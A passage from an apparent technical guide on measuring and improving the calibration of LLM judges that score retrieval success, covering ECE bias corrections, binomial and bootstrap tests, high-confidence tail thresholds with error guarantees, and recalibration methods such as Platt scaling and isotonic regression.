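A correction removes bias but not random error, which is often larger. Siegert simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts, using six possible forecast values and a true reliability of 0.0338. The usual estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average. The corrected estimate was too low by 0.0012 on average, which is no more than chance would produce in 100 samples. But both estimates varied between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the correction lowered the average squared error by only 5%.

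The correction can also produce a negative reliability, which just means that the gaps were smaller than expected from chance alone. The correction is least dependable for rarely used grades. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021) note in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* that the subtracted term becomes large for small groups. If a grade has two queries and one is a hit, the correction subtracts 0.25 from its squared gap. A grade with a single query can't be corrected.

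Kumar and colleagues proved that this correction matters more as the number of levels grows. To estimate squared calibration error to within a fixed percentage, the uncorrected method needs a sample proportional to the number of levels, while the corrected method needs one proportional to the square root of that number. In their tests on an image classifier with 100 bins, the corrected estimates were much closer to the true error than the uncorrected ones. With ten bins the results were mixed, although the correction avoided very bad estimates. For a judge with six levels and 1,000 queries, the correction will rarely change a conclusion.

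For ECE itself they propose a simulation:

1. At each level, draw a new hit rate from a normal distribution centred on the observed rate, with the standard error given above.
2. Compute the ECE from these simulated rates, and repeat many times.
3. Subtract the observed ECE from the average simulated one. The difference estimates the bias.
4. Subtract that difference from the observed ECE.

For the running example, this gives about 0.105. Kumar and colleagues call the method a heuristic. It corrects too little when the judge is well calibrated, because it treats chance gaps in the sample as real. For a perfectly calibrated judge, it removes only about 41% (√2 − 1) of the bias, which would reduce an average bias of 0.025 to 0.015.

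### Measuring improvement on held-out queries

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid the upward bias by using different queries to find the errors and to measure them. For a judge with six levels, a simple version of their method works like this:

1. Split the queries into five parts and set one aside.
2. Use the other four parts to decide, for each level, whether the score is too low or too high.
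3. For each query in the part set aside, take outcome minus score if the level's score seemed too low, and score minus outcome if it seemed too high. Average these values.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the five results.

On average, a level contributes its true gap if step 2 finds the right direction, and minus that gap if it finds the wrong one. A calibrated level contributes zero on average either way. The estimate can therefore be too low on average but never too high, apart from a small effect of rounding negative results up to zero. Only the direction of each error matters, so a crude estimate of the hit rate is often enough.

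Berta and colleagues tested the method on the predictions of 176 real two-class models, generating new outcomes from known probabilities so they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that found and measured errors on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of cases, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error.

The advantage in accuracy was small, however. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE, and methods that reused the data were better at ranking models by their error. For a retrieval judge, the main benefit is that the held-out estimate is conservative, so overfitting can't explain a value clearly above zero.

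### Testing each score level

If a team only wants to know whether the data contradict the judge's stated probabilities, and the scores take few values, it can use a test described in *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023). For each score value, an exact binomial test gives a *p*-value, which is the probability of a number of hits at least as unlikely as the observed one if the score is right.

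Six tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/6, or 0.0083.

| Judge score | Stated probability | Queries | Expected hits | Observed hits | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 300 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 150 | 30 | 45 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
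| 3 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 55 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 126 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 176 | 0 |

Levels 0, 1 and 5 fail. The other three pass, but this doesn't show that their scores are right. Level 3 had 55 hits in 100 queries, which gives a 95% interval for the hit rate of about 0.45 to 0.64. Its score of 0.6 could still be 15 points too high.

The zeros in the last column need care, because one contrary case is enough to reject a stated probability of 0 or 1. If level 5 had 9,999 hits in 10,000 queries, the test would reject it as firmly as it does here, even if the one miss came from a wrong gold label.

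It is better to decide in advance how large an error would matter and test for that. If the team tolerates 5 points, level 5 fails unless its true hit rate could be 0.95 or higher, and 176 hits in 200 still rule that out (*p* below 0.001). With a tolerance of 10 points, the rate need only be 0.90 or higher, and the data are compatible with that (*p* of about 0.2). Level 5, the judge's top score, therefore fails at a tolerance of 5 points but does not fail at 10, where only level 0 does.

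*T-Cal* shows that a test can reject calibration even when the measured error is small. Lee and colleagues tested nine image classifiers, each recalibrated with two methods that output a limited set of probabilities. The corrected calibration errors were all between 0.01% and 0.20%, yet the binomial tests rejected calibration for 17 of the 18 combinations of classifier and method. One of the methods, histogram binning, can output exactly 0 or 1, which may explain some of the rejections.

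### Intervals for the calibration error

The usual way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap. It draws 1,000 queries at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the measure on that sample. After many repetitions, the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For the running example's ECE, it would be roughly 0.09 to 0.14.

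Resampling works less well for a judge with a small error, because each resample adds new sampling noise to the noise already in the data. If a perfectly calibrated judge had a measured ECE of 0.025, its resamples would average about 0.036, and the interval would almost never include the true value, zero. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals for squared calibration error contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the error is small. The paper proposes an interval based on a corrected estimate, which can include zero. Its theory is for continuous scores and a number of bins that grows with the sample, so it doesn't directly apply to scores with six levels.

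The bootstrap is safer for the hit rates at each level, and for the signed gap and the Brier score, which are simple averages with no upward bias. A better way to check whether an ECE could be due to chance is to keep the scores, generate each outcome at random from its stated probability, and see how large the ECE gets. Lee and colleagues found that this kind of simulation kept false alarms close to the intended 5% for their own measure of calibration error. With the probabilities in the first table of this section, fewer than one simulation in 20 would give an ECE above 0.04.

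### Queries that share a document or conversation

The calculations so far assume that the queries are independent. Benchmarks often include many questions about the same document or conversation, and if the retriever handles one document badly, most of the questions about it will be misses. Such a sample contains less information than the same number of independent queries.

Suppose the 1,000 queries came from 50 documents, with 20 queries each, and the errors (outcome minus score) of two queries about the same document had a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average error would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as for 1,000 independent queries, or about the same as for 345 independent queries. The 95% interval for the signed gap of −0.052 would widen from [−0.079, −0.025] to [−0.097, −0.007].

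Results for queries about the same document may be dependent, so the bootstrap resamples whole documents. Each sample draws 50 documents with replacement and keeps all of each document's queries together, which preserves any dependence among them without the need to estimate it. The binomial tests assume that queries are independent, so their *p*-values will usually be too small when queries are grouped by document.

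*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to seven language models that judged whether students' answers met rubric items. The models rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with the decisions' accuracy. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of students, keeping each student's answers together. The 95% intervals for ECE were typically between 0.014 and 0.057 wide, with a median width of 0.021, even though the three data sets had between 3,559 and 10,804 answers each.

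Even these intervals may be too narrow for some purposes. One chemistry data set had 8,392 answers to only four questions. Resampling students shows how the result might change with new students, but not with new questions. A retrieval team should resample whatever will be new in use, usually documents or conversations. It also needs a reasonable number of them, and LoCoMo has only ten conversations.

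### Comparing two judges on the same queries

Separate intervals for two judges' errors can overlap even when one judge is clearly better. If both judges score the same queries, some of the chance variation affects them equally. For example, a sample with many misleading passages makes both look worse. Paired resampling removes this shared variation. Each bootstrap sample draws queries (or whole documents), keeps both judges' scores for each one, and computes the difference between the judges' errors. The interval is calculated from these differences.

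The running example shows how much pairing helps if we treat dividing by five and the midpoint convention as two judges. Their Brier scores are 0.1864 and 0.1756, and their separate 95% intervals, about 0.168 to 0.205 and 0.160 to 0.191, overlap heavily. The paired interval for the difference of 0.0108 is about 0.008 to 0.014, well above zero. Pairing helps more than usual here because the two judges' grades are identical. Two different judges would disagree on more queries, so pairing would help less.

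Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues made paired comparisons of stated confidence with self-consistency, the share of five repeated decisions that agreed. On the chemistry answers, stated confidence was better for all seven models, with a median difference in ECE of 0.086 and a typical interval of 0.070 to 0.089. On a set of short science answers, it was better for six models and significantly worse for the seventh. The researchers also limited the expected share of false positives among their significant results, which is sensible with so many comparisons.

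ECE is biased upward by an amount that can differ between judges, and pairing does not remove this bias. A calibrated judge that spreads 1,000 queries over 21 grades has an expected ECE about 0.02 higher than one that uses six, so a comparison of raw ECE would favour the coarser scale even though both judges are calibrated. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, so it is better for comparing judges with different scales.

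## The high-confidence tail: why the top scores are reported separately

The Brier score and the ECE average over all queries, but many systems treat high and low scores differently. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a system accepts high-confidence outputs automatically and sends low-confidence ones to a person. A miss at the top score therefore goes into an answer without review, while a miss at a low score leads to another search or a few minutes of someone's time.

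An average can hide a rise in these serious errors. Suppose the judge in the running example graded 1,000 queries about another document collection and gave each score as often as before, but there were 30 fewer hits at level 0 and 30 fewer at level 5. By-level ECE would still be 0.110 and the Brier score would still be 0.1864, because the smaller error at level 0 would exactly offset the larger one at level 5. The signed gap would improve from −0.052 to 0.008. But the misses with a score of 5 would rise from 24 to 54, so a team that answered every query scored 5 without review would give more than twice as many unsupported answers.

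### Tail hit rate and retained share

The high-confidence tail is the set of cases whose normalised score is at or above a chosen threshold. The tail hit rate is the share of those cases that are hits, and the retained share is the fraction of all cases that fall in the tail. A report needs both, because a stricter threshold usually raises the hit rate by keeping fewer cases.

In the running example, 176 of the 200 queries with a score of 5 are hits, so the tail hit rate is 0.88 and the retained share is 20%. Adding score 4 to the tail gives 302 hits in 350 queries, which lowers the hit rate to 0.863 and raises the retained share to 35%. With the payoffs from the first section (1 for an answer built on good evidence, −4 for one built on missing evidence), answering only at score 5 earns 80 points and answering at scores 4 and 5 earns 110.

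The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true hit rates consistent with the observed counts. Score 5 had 176 hits in 200, and its interval runs from 0.83 to 0.92. If the true rate were at the lower end, 176 or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 176 or fewer would be equally rare. For scores 4 and 5 together, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.90. Chance could explain the difference between the hit rates of 0.84 at score 4 and 0.88 at score 5, so these 1,000 queries don't establish that a 5 is more likely to be a hit than a 4.

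### Four meanings of "coverage"

Papers use the word "coverage" for both of these numbers, and for two others:

- **The tail hit rate.** Some papers call this "coverage at α", where α is the score threshold.
- **The retained share.** This is the usual meaning in work on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer.
- **The share of confidence intervals that contain the true value.** A method for 95% intervals has good coverage if about 95% of its intervals do.
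- **The number of bins in use.** Lin and colleagues count how many of ten confidence bins contain at least one case, to detect recalibrated scores that have collapsed to nearly a single value.

At score 5 in the running example, coverage is 0.88 by the first meaning and 0.20 by the second. The symbol α is also ambiguous. In selective prediction it is usually the highest error rate the user will accept, so a requirement of 95% correct means α = 0.05. The published LoCoMo table examined later has figures for a high-confidence tail, and a reader needs to know which of these quantities they are.

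### Thresholds above 0.8 on a six-level scale

On a 0-to-5 scale, thresholds of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99 all select the same 200 queries, those with a score of 5. The "tail hit rate at 0.95" is therefore the hit rate at score 5. Under the midpoint convention, a score of 5 becomes 0.917, so a threshold of 0.95 selects nothing, even though the judge's grades are the same. Naming the tail by its raw grade is clearer.

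A threshold of 0.95 is also easy to confuse with a required hit rate of 95%. The mean normalised score in this tail is 1.0, so calibration would require every query in it to be a hit. The 95% requirement is a different, legitimate test of whether the hit rate is good enough for someone's purpose. A top level with a true hit rate of 0.97 would meet that requirement despite being 3 points overconfident. A judge with finer scores might give 0.92 to 500 queries, of which 460 were hits. It would be perfectly calibrated at that score but miss the 95% requirement. Score 5 in the running example fails both tests, since even the upper end of its interval, 0.92, is below 0.95.

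Including score 4 in the tail lowers the mean score to 0.914 and shrinks the gap between the mean score and the hit rate from 12 points to 5. Most of that improvement comes from averaging an underconfident level with an overconfident one, so it doesn't make a score of 5 more reliable.

### How many cases a 95% requirement needs

Showing with 95% confidence that the hit rate is at least 95% takes at least 59 tail cases with no misses. If the true hit rate were 0.95, the chance of 59 hits in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, while the chance of 58 in a row would be slightly above 5%. One miss raises the minimum to 93 cases, two misses to 124, and four to 181. If a judge gives its top score to 20% of queries, getting 59 tail cases takes about 300 labelled queries.

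A sample of 59 is also too small to test a good judge fairly. A tail with a true hit rate of 0.99 would pass only 55% of the time, because a single miss means failure. With 200 tail cases, the test allows four misses, and the same tail would pass about 95% of the time.

Wrong gold labels can change whether score 5 passes. With 200 cases, a 90% requirement allows 12 misses, and score 5 has 24, so it fails. If half of those misses came from relevant passages that the gold labels left unmarked, correcting the labels would let it just pass.

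### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The same calculation can be used to choose a threshold. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, do this for a judge that decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct and abstains when it is too uncertain. For a retrieval judge, the basic procedure would be:

1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate in the tail, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ, which is usually 5%.
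2. Collect labelled queries like those the system will receive.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, count the queries in the tail and the misses among them.
4. Calculate the exact binomial upper bound, which is the highest miss rate at which so few misses would still have a probability of at least δ.
5. If the bound is no higher than α, accept the threshold and try the next lower one. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

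The table applies steps 3 and 4 to the running example.

| Lowest score accepted | Retained share | Misses / queries | Tail hit rate | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 24 / 200 | 0.880 | 0.165 |
| 4 | 35% | 48 / 350 | 0.863 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 45% | 93 / 450 | 0.793 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 55% | 153 / 550 | 0.722 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 70% | 258 / 700 | 0.631 | 0.400 |
| 0 | 100% | 498 / 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.524 |

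With α = 0.20, the thresholds at 5 and 4 pass and the one at 3 fails, so the system would accept 35% of queries. With α = 0.15, none of them pass. The observed miss rate at score 5 is 12%, but we can't rule out a true rate of 16% from 200 cases.

With only six score levels, there are few thresholds to choose from. Any α from 0.18 to 0.24 gives the same result as 0.20. A team that could tolerate misses in 20% of its answers gets them in about 14%. It can't use the difference to answer a few more queries, because lowering the threshold to 3 would add all 100 queries with that score, 45 of which are misses.

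*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) found a similar limit with real judges that compared two responses and picked the better one. The paper tested an earlier method, Trust or Escalate, using the votes of five simulated annotators as the confidence score. The score could only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the method could effectively accept only the unanimous cases. At α = 0.10, it kept 17% to 23% of comparisons on one benchmark. The paper's own method kept 25% to 54% with a continuous score, but it also used a less strict rule, so the coarse score explains only part of the difference.

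Using few thresholds does reduce the risk that an unsafe one looks safe by chance. The bound in step 4 is valid for a threshold chosen in advance, and this risk grows as more thresholds are tried. The fixed order in step 5 solves this for a fixed scale, because the procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The full system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* can't use a fixed order as easily. It sends uncertain cases to a web search and a second judgment, so it has two thresholds, and the software searches every pair of values in the calibration data for the pair that keeps the most cases. With 1,000 calibration questions, that could be a million pairs. Dividing δ by the number of pairs restores the guarantee, but at α = 0.20 this cut the retained share from 82% to 5% on one benchmark and from 74% to 30% on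 another. The main results don't include this correction, so the paper's proof doesn't fully cover them. In the running example, which has six thresholds, the correction would raise the bound for scores 4 and 5 from 0.171 to 0.187, still below 0.20.

### Results and assumptions

The researchers tested the uncorrected method with four small judge models on answers from two models, one of which was also a judge. They used 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answer model and benchmark. But the method accepted few verdicts under strict targets. At α = 0.05, it accepted no more than 21% of cases in any combination, and none in many.

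Retrieval made more difference than a better threshold could have. With α = 0.20 on the Natural Questions benchmark, one judge kept 7% of cases without web search and 82% when it could search the web for low-confidence cases.

These methods assume that later cases come from the same source as the calibration data. When *SCOPE* applied thresholds set for a 10% error rate on an easy benchmark to two harder ones, the error rates were 15% to 20%. Changes in the search results had less effect on the error rate. When *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches three months later, the pages had changed considerably, but the error rate was still below the target.

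Wrong labels mostly reduce the retained share. In another *SCOPE* experiment, randomly reversing 10% of the calibration labels lowered one judge's retained share from 55% to 2%, while its error rate on correctly labelled test data fell. Gold labels that miss valid passages would probably also reduce a retrieval judge's retained share, because they make the tail look worse than it is. Labels that wrongly count misses as hits would make the tail look better than it is and could make the guarantee false.

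Treating the score as a probability without any calibration is much worse. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) wanted judges to agree with people in at least 85% of accepted cases. Accepting cases with a confidence of at least 0.85 never met that target in 1,000 random splits on two of four data sets, and met it in at most 36% of splits on the others. Trust or Escalate should have met it in at least 90% of splits, but did so in 37% to 91%, depending on the data set and the judges. Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to confidence scores that don't always rise with agreement. But the guarantee of a test that stops at its first failure should hold even then, so noise in the test halves may explain part of the shortfall.

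### A less strict rule

The rule in *SCOPE* needs no binomial calculation. It accepts a threshold if

(errors + 1) / accepted cases ≤ α

and uses the lowest threshold that qualifies. In the running example, this gives 25/200 = 0.125 for score 5 and 49/350 = 0.14 for scores 4 and 5. With α = 0.15 the system would accept both scores, whereas the exact bound rejects even score 5 alone. For a 95% requirement, 20 hits without a miss are enough instead of 59. A tail with a true hit rate of only 0.90 would produce 20 hits in a row about 12% of the time.

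The paper presents the rule as a guarantee that the average error rate among accepted cases is at most α, but the proof has a gap. It treats a new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, although only the calibration cases helped to set the threshold. For example, a judge might be wrong 15% of the time and have confidence scores that carry no information. With α = 0.10, the rule will still accept some cases whenever the ten most confident calibration cases happen to be correct, which has a probability of about 20%. On average, 15% of the new cases accepted will then be wrong, which exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 10%.

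The judges in the paper's main tests had informative scores, and the rule worked well. With α = 0.10, four judges on three benchmarks had average error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% and kept 25% to 98% of cases. But these are averages over 1,000 splits. For a fifth judge on one of the benchmarks, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many splits. A team that will calibrate only once should probably use the exact bound.

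### TH-Score

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine accuracy and retained share in one number:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage

The percentage is the share of cases where the judge's confidence is above 90 or below 10 on a 0-to-100 scale, and the accuracy is the judge's accuracy on those cases. The score is zero if the judge is no more accurate on them than a coin toss.

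Most of the 14 models tested on JudgeBench were overconfident. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses, with one correct response in each. GPT-4o was right on 50% of the pairs, no better than guessing, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39. Mistral-Nemo had extreme confidence on 89% of pairs but was right on only 20% of those, which gave it the lowest TH-Score, −11.64. The highest was 17.52, but one table lists it for Qwen3-235B and another for DeepSeek-R1. The printed scores are also about half what the formula produces, though this doesn't affect the ranking.

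The result depends on where the extreme ranges begin. The table shows GPT-4.1 with three choices.

| Confidence ranges | Share of pairs | Accuracy | TH-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95 or below 5 | 1.1% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Above 90 or below 10 | 38.0% | 0.83 | 7.55 |
| Above 85 or below 15 | 74.3% | 0.69 | 7.88 |

GPT-4.1 scores far below R1-Distill-Llama with the narrowest ranges (0.37 against 5.42), but above it with the other two sets of ranges. Much of this difference probably depends on which round numbers each model gives most often. Tian and colleagues chose the middle-width ranges because most models had enough cases in them to compare.

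As printed, the definition's ranges exclude confidences of exactly 0 and 100, so a 0-to-5 retrieval judge would have no cases in them. It is also unclear what "accuracy" means in the low range. When a model chooses between two responses, a confidence below 10 makes little sense, because the model could have picked the other one. But a retrieval judge often gives a 0, and a miss at that score means the judge was right. If accuracy meant the hit rate, the judge would lose points for correctly giving failed searches a 0.

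Even when applied only to the high range, the formula trades accuracy against retained share at a fixed rate. In the running example, it gives 15.31 for a tail of scores 4 and 5, and 15.34 for a tail that also includes score 3. Under the payoffs used earlier, however, the first tail gains 110 points and the second loses 15.

A single score also doesn't show the sample size. GPT-4.1's perfect accuracy in the narrowest ranges comes from four pairs, so we can say with 95% confidence only that its true accuracy is at least 47%. DeepSeek-R1 is also perfect, but on 131 pairs, which raises that lower bound to 97.7%. Reporting the number of cases and the number correct would let readers see this difference and weigh errors by how much they matter for their own use.

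### Confident predictions of A/B tests

A judge can have a high tail hit rate simply because the base rate is high. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) studies a judge that predicts from screenshots which of two versions of a web page won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to a random group of visitors. The paper comes from Squoosh, which sells the judge, and declares this conflict of interest.

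The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, votes 16 to 20 times on each test. Its confidence is the difference between the votes for the two versions, divided by the total votes. Dooskin measures agreement with the real winners by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column below includes only A/B tests with a statistically significant winner, because 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without one.

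| Minimum vote margin | Share of tests called | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant tests (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.141 | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| 1.0 (unanimous) | 25% | 0.268 | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

On the significant tests, only the calls with a margin of at least 0.6 matched the real winners more often than chance could explain. That margin was one of four that Dooskin tried, and stricter margins were no better, so the result could be partly luck.

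A follow-up on 109 other tests, with a rule fixed in advance, did not reproduce the improvement. The judge was unanimous on 33 tests and right on 75.8% of them, whereas always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 93.9%. Kappa was −0.10, with an interval from −0.20 to 0. Dooskin had calculated that a reliable answer would take about 140 unanimous calls, so the follow-up neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result.

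In all 31 tests where the votes were unanimous in both this run and an earlier one, the two runs picked the same version. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from this judge carry about as much information as two independent votes, because the model mostly repeats the same answer. The same could be true of a retrieval judge whose confidence scores come from repeated votes.

A report should therefore give the base rate alongside the tail hit rate. In the running example, the hit rate of 0.88 at score 5 is 38 percentage points above the base rate of 0.502. On a collection where 90% of searches succeed, the same hit rate would be slightly worse than accepting queries at random.

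## Recalibrating the scores and checking that the fix carries over

Recalibration replaces each judge score with a probability learned from labelled queries. The judge, its prompt and its grades stay the same, so most of the work is labelling. Methods that learn only one or two numbers from the labels can leave real errors uncorrected, while those that learn many can fit chance variation in the sample.

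The running example shows both problems if we randomly split its 1,000 queries in half, fit each method on the first 500 and test it on the other 500.

### Four ways to replace a score

The simplest method adds the same amount to every score. In the first half, the mean score is 0.45 and the hit rate is 0.504, so the shift is +0.054. This corrects the average, but the judge's lowest scores are too low and its highest are too high, and the shift raises both. It also turns a score of 1 into 1.054, which we have to cap at 1.

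Platt scaling learns two numbers, a slope *a* and an intercept *b*:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × grade + *b*))

The slope sets how steeply the probability rises with the grade, and the intercept moves the whole curve up or down. The software finds the values that make the observed hits and misses most likely, which for the first half are *a* = 0.72 and *b* = −1.56. Many programs use the log-odds of the normalised score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the grade. The log-odds are infinite for scores of 0 and 1, so these programs first clip the scores, often to a millionth above 0 and a millionth below 1. A 5 then has log-odds of 13.8 and a 4 only 1.4. Using the whole-number grade avoids this artificial gap, which distorts the curve.

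Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the score rises. It starts from the hit rate at each score level, then merges any level that has a lower rate than the one below and gives both their combined rate. In the first half, 66 of 75 queries at level 4 were hits (0.880) and 86 of 100 at level 5 (0.860), so both levels get 152/175, or 0.869.

A lookup table uses each level's own hit rate, even if the rates are out of order.

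| Judge score | Queries in each half | Shift | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Lookup table | Hit rate in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.054 | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 75 | 0.254 | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.454 | 0.470 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.654 | 0.645 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 75 | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
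| 5 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.900 |

### Fitting and testing on different queries

The next table compares each method's error on the queries used to fit it with its error on the other half. The error is by-level ECE, calculated with the original grades.

| Method | ECE, first half | ECE, second half | Brier score, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score divided by five | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.1908 |
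| Shift | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.1856 |
| Platt scaling | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.1755 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.003 | 0.057 | 0.1761 |
| Lookup table | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.1765 |

The lookup table always has zero ECE on the queries used to fit it, so a team that tested it on those queries would report perfect calibration for any judge. On new queries, its ECE is 0.060. Much of that is due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an expected ECE of about 0.036 on 500 queries.

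Platt scaling, isotonic regression and the lookup table have nearly the same Brier score on the second half, so this test gives no reason to prefer one. They differ at level 4, where Platt scaling gives a score of 0.788. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would reject those queries, although 84% of them are hits across both halves. Platt scaling's curve has only two parameters, so it can't match the steep rise between levels 3 and 4. With 100 or more labelled queries at every level, a lookup table is probably the better choice, and with a few dozen, Platt scaling is safer.

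A plain lookup table is unreliable for rarely used levels. If a level has three queries and all are hits, the table gives it a probability of 1. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) estimates how often each of several judges is right by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record. For this level, that gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.8. This shrinks every estimate towards 0.5, which makes little sense for a top score. We could instead shrink towards the Platt curve by adding ten imaginary queries with the hit rate the curve predicts. At level 5 the curve predicts 0.884, so three hits out of three would give (3 + 8.84)/13 = 0.91. Level 5 actually has 100 queries, so the rule only moves its estimate from 0.860 to 0.862.

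A team that can't set aside half its labels for testing can use cross-fitting, which splits the data into five parts, as V-ECE does, and recalibrates the scores in each part with a map fitted without that part. Khan and Misri did this for Laya's confidence scores, with a separate map for each of four question groups. Isotonic regression had an average ECE of 0.000 on the items used to fit it and 0.074 on the others, while Platt scaling had 0.035 and 0.046. Platt scaling needed about 20 labelled items per group to cut the original error by at least 35%, a table of binned hit rates needed 40, and isotonic regression needed 80. In a group of 25 items, every probability from isotonic regression was exactly 0 or 1.

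Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) also found in *CalArena* that smooth curves beat binned methods, in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. This is weaker evidence for a six-level judge because their models gave continuous probabilities, which lose information when binned. A lookup table with one entry per grade keeps all the information in the judge's grades.

### Why the ranking stays the same

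The AUROC depends only on how each hit's score compares with each miss's. The running example has 502 hits and 498 misses, which make 249,996 pairs. The hit has the higher score in 186,999 pairs, and the two scores tie in 31,248. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.811.

A strictly increasing map, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, doesn't change this number. It preserves the order of the queries' scores, including ties, so every pair counts as before, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. For the same reason, any set of queries that a threshold can select after recalibration is one that a different threshold could select before it.

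Merging levels changes the ranking. Applying the isotonic map from the first half to all 1,000 queries would tie levels 4 and 5 and lower the AUROC to 0.808. The lookup table would put level 4 above level 5, lowering the AUROC to 0.806. These losses are small because the two levels have similar hit rates. Merging levels 0 and 5 would lower the AUROC far more.

### The Czech study of retrieval success

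Veselý and colleagues ran the closest published test of recalibration for a retrieval judge. They used Qwen3.5-35B as the judge and counted a hit when the top ten included a page that was sufficient by itself. They used 80% of the 14,514 queries in the eight collections for fitting and tested on the other 2,905.

Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.249 to 0.041 and left the AUROC at 0.649. It lowered the scores of both failed and successful searches, but successful searches fell further, so their average lead over failed searches shrank from 0.098 to 0.047.

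For a calibrated score, that difference between hits and misses equals the Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over always predicting the base rate. The recalibrated judge's skill was therefore only about 0.05. Its scores were now calibrated, but they were close to the base rate for nearly every query.

A small classifier predicted retrieval success better than the judge did. The researchers trained it on 24 features, none of which required reading the documents. Most describe the pattern of the retriever's similarity scores, such as the gap between the first and tenth results or how quickly the scores fall off. Others describe properties of the query, such as its length. The classifier's AUROC was 0.856, and its average score was 0.394 higher for successful searches than for failed ones. It took 2 milliseconds per query, compared with 6.3 seconds for the judge. Adding the judge's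 score as a 25th feature raised the AUROC to 0.863, an increase that could be due to chance.

The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because it learned from more than a thousand labelled queries in each collection. When the researchers tested it on a collection left out of its training, its AUROC dropped to 0.706, still above the judge's 0.649 but by a much smaller margin.

The judge did better on the Czech nuclear regulator's documents. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.118 to 0.061 when a hit meant a sufficient page in the top five. With the top ten, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.905 for the classifier and 0.931 for the two combined. Adding the judge to the classifier also helped with the test set's 100 questions about topics missing from the documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge and the classifier would each have answered 12 of these questions, and the combination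 would have answered six or seven.

The regulator's test set had only 302 queries, all written by GPT-4o, and real users may ask different questions. The researchers also designed their features using the regulator's training data. They tested one retriever and one local judge, and they say a stronger judge could narrow the gap. Their result is a reason to try the retriever's scores as a baseline, but it doesn't show that judges in general add little.

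### Moving a map to a new task

All these tests used the same kind of data to fit the map and to check it. Afrin and Shihab fitted maps on one task and used them on another. Their judges read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then gave a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the candidate was. The eight tasks included mathematics, code and summarisation. The main experiment covered every ordered pair of tasks for each of eight small judges (at most 7 billion parameters), a total of 448 transfers.

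The table also includes temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number and so moves every score towards 0.5 or away from it.

| Method | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
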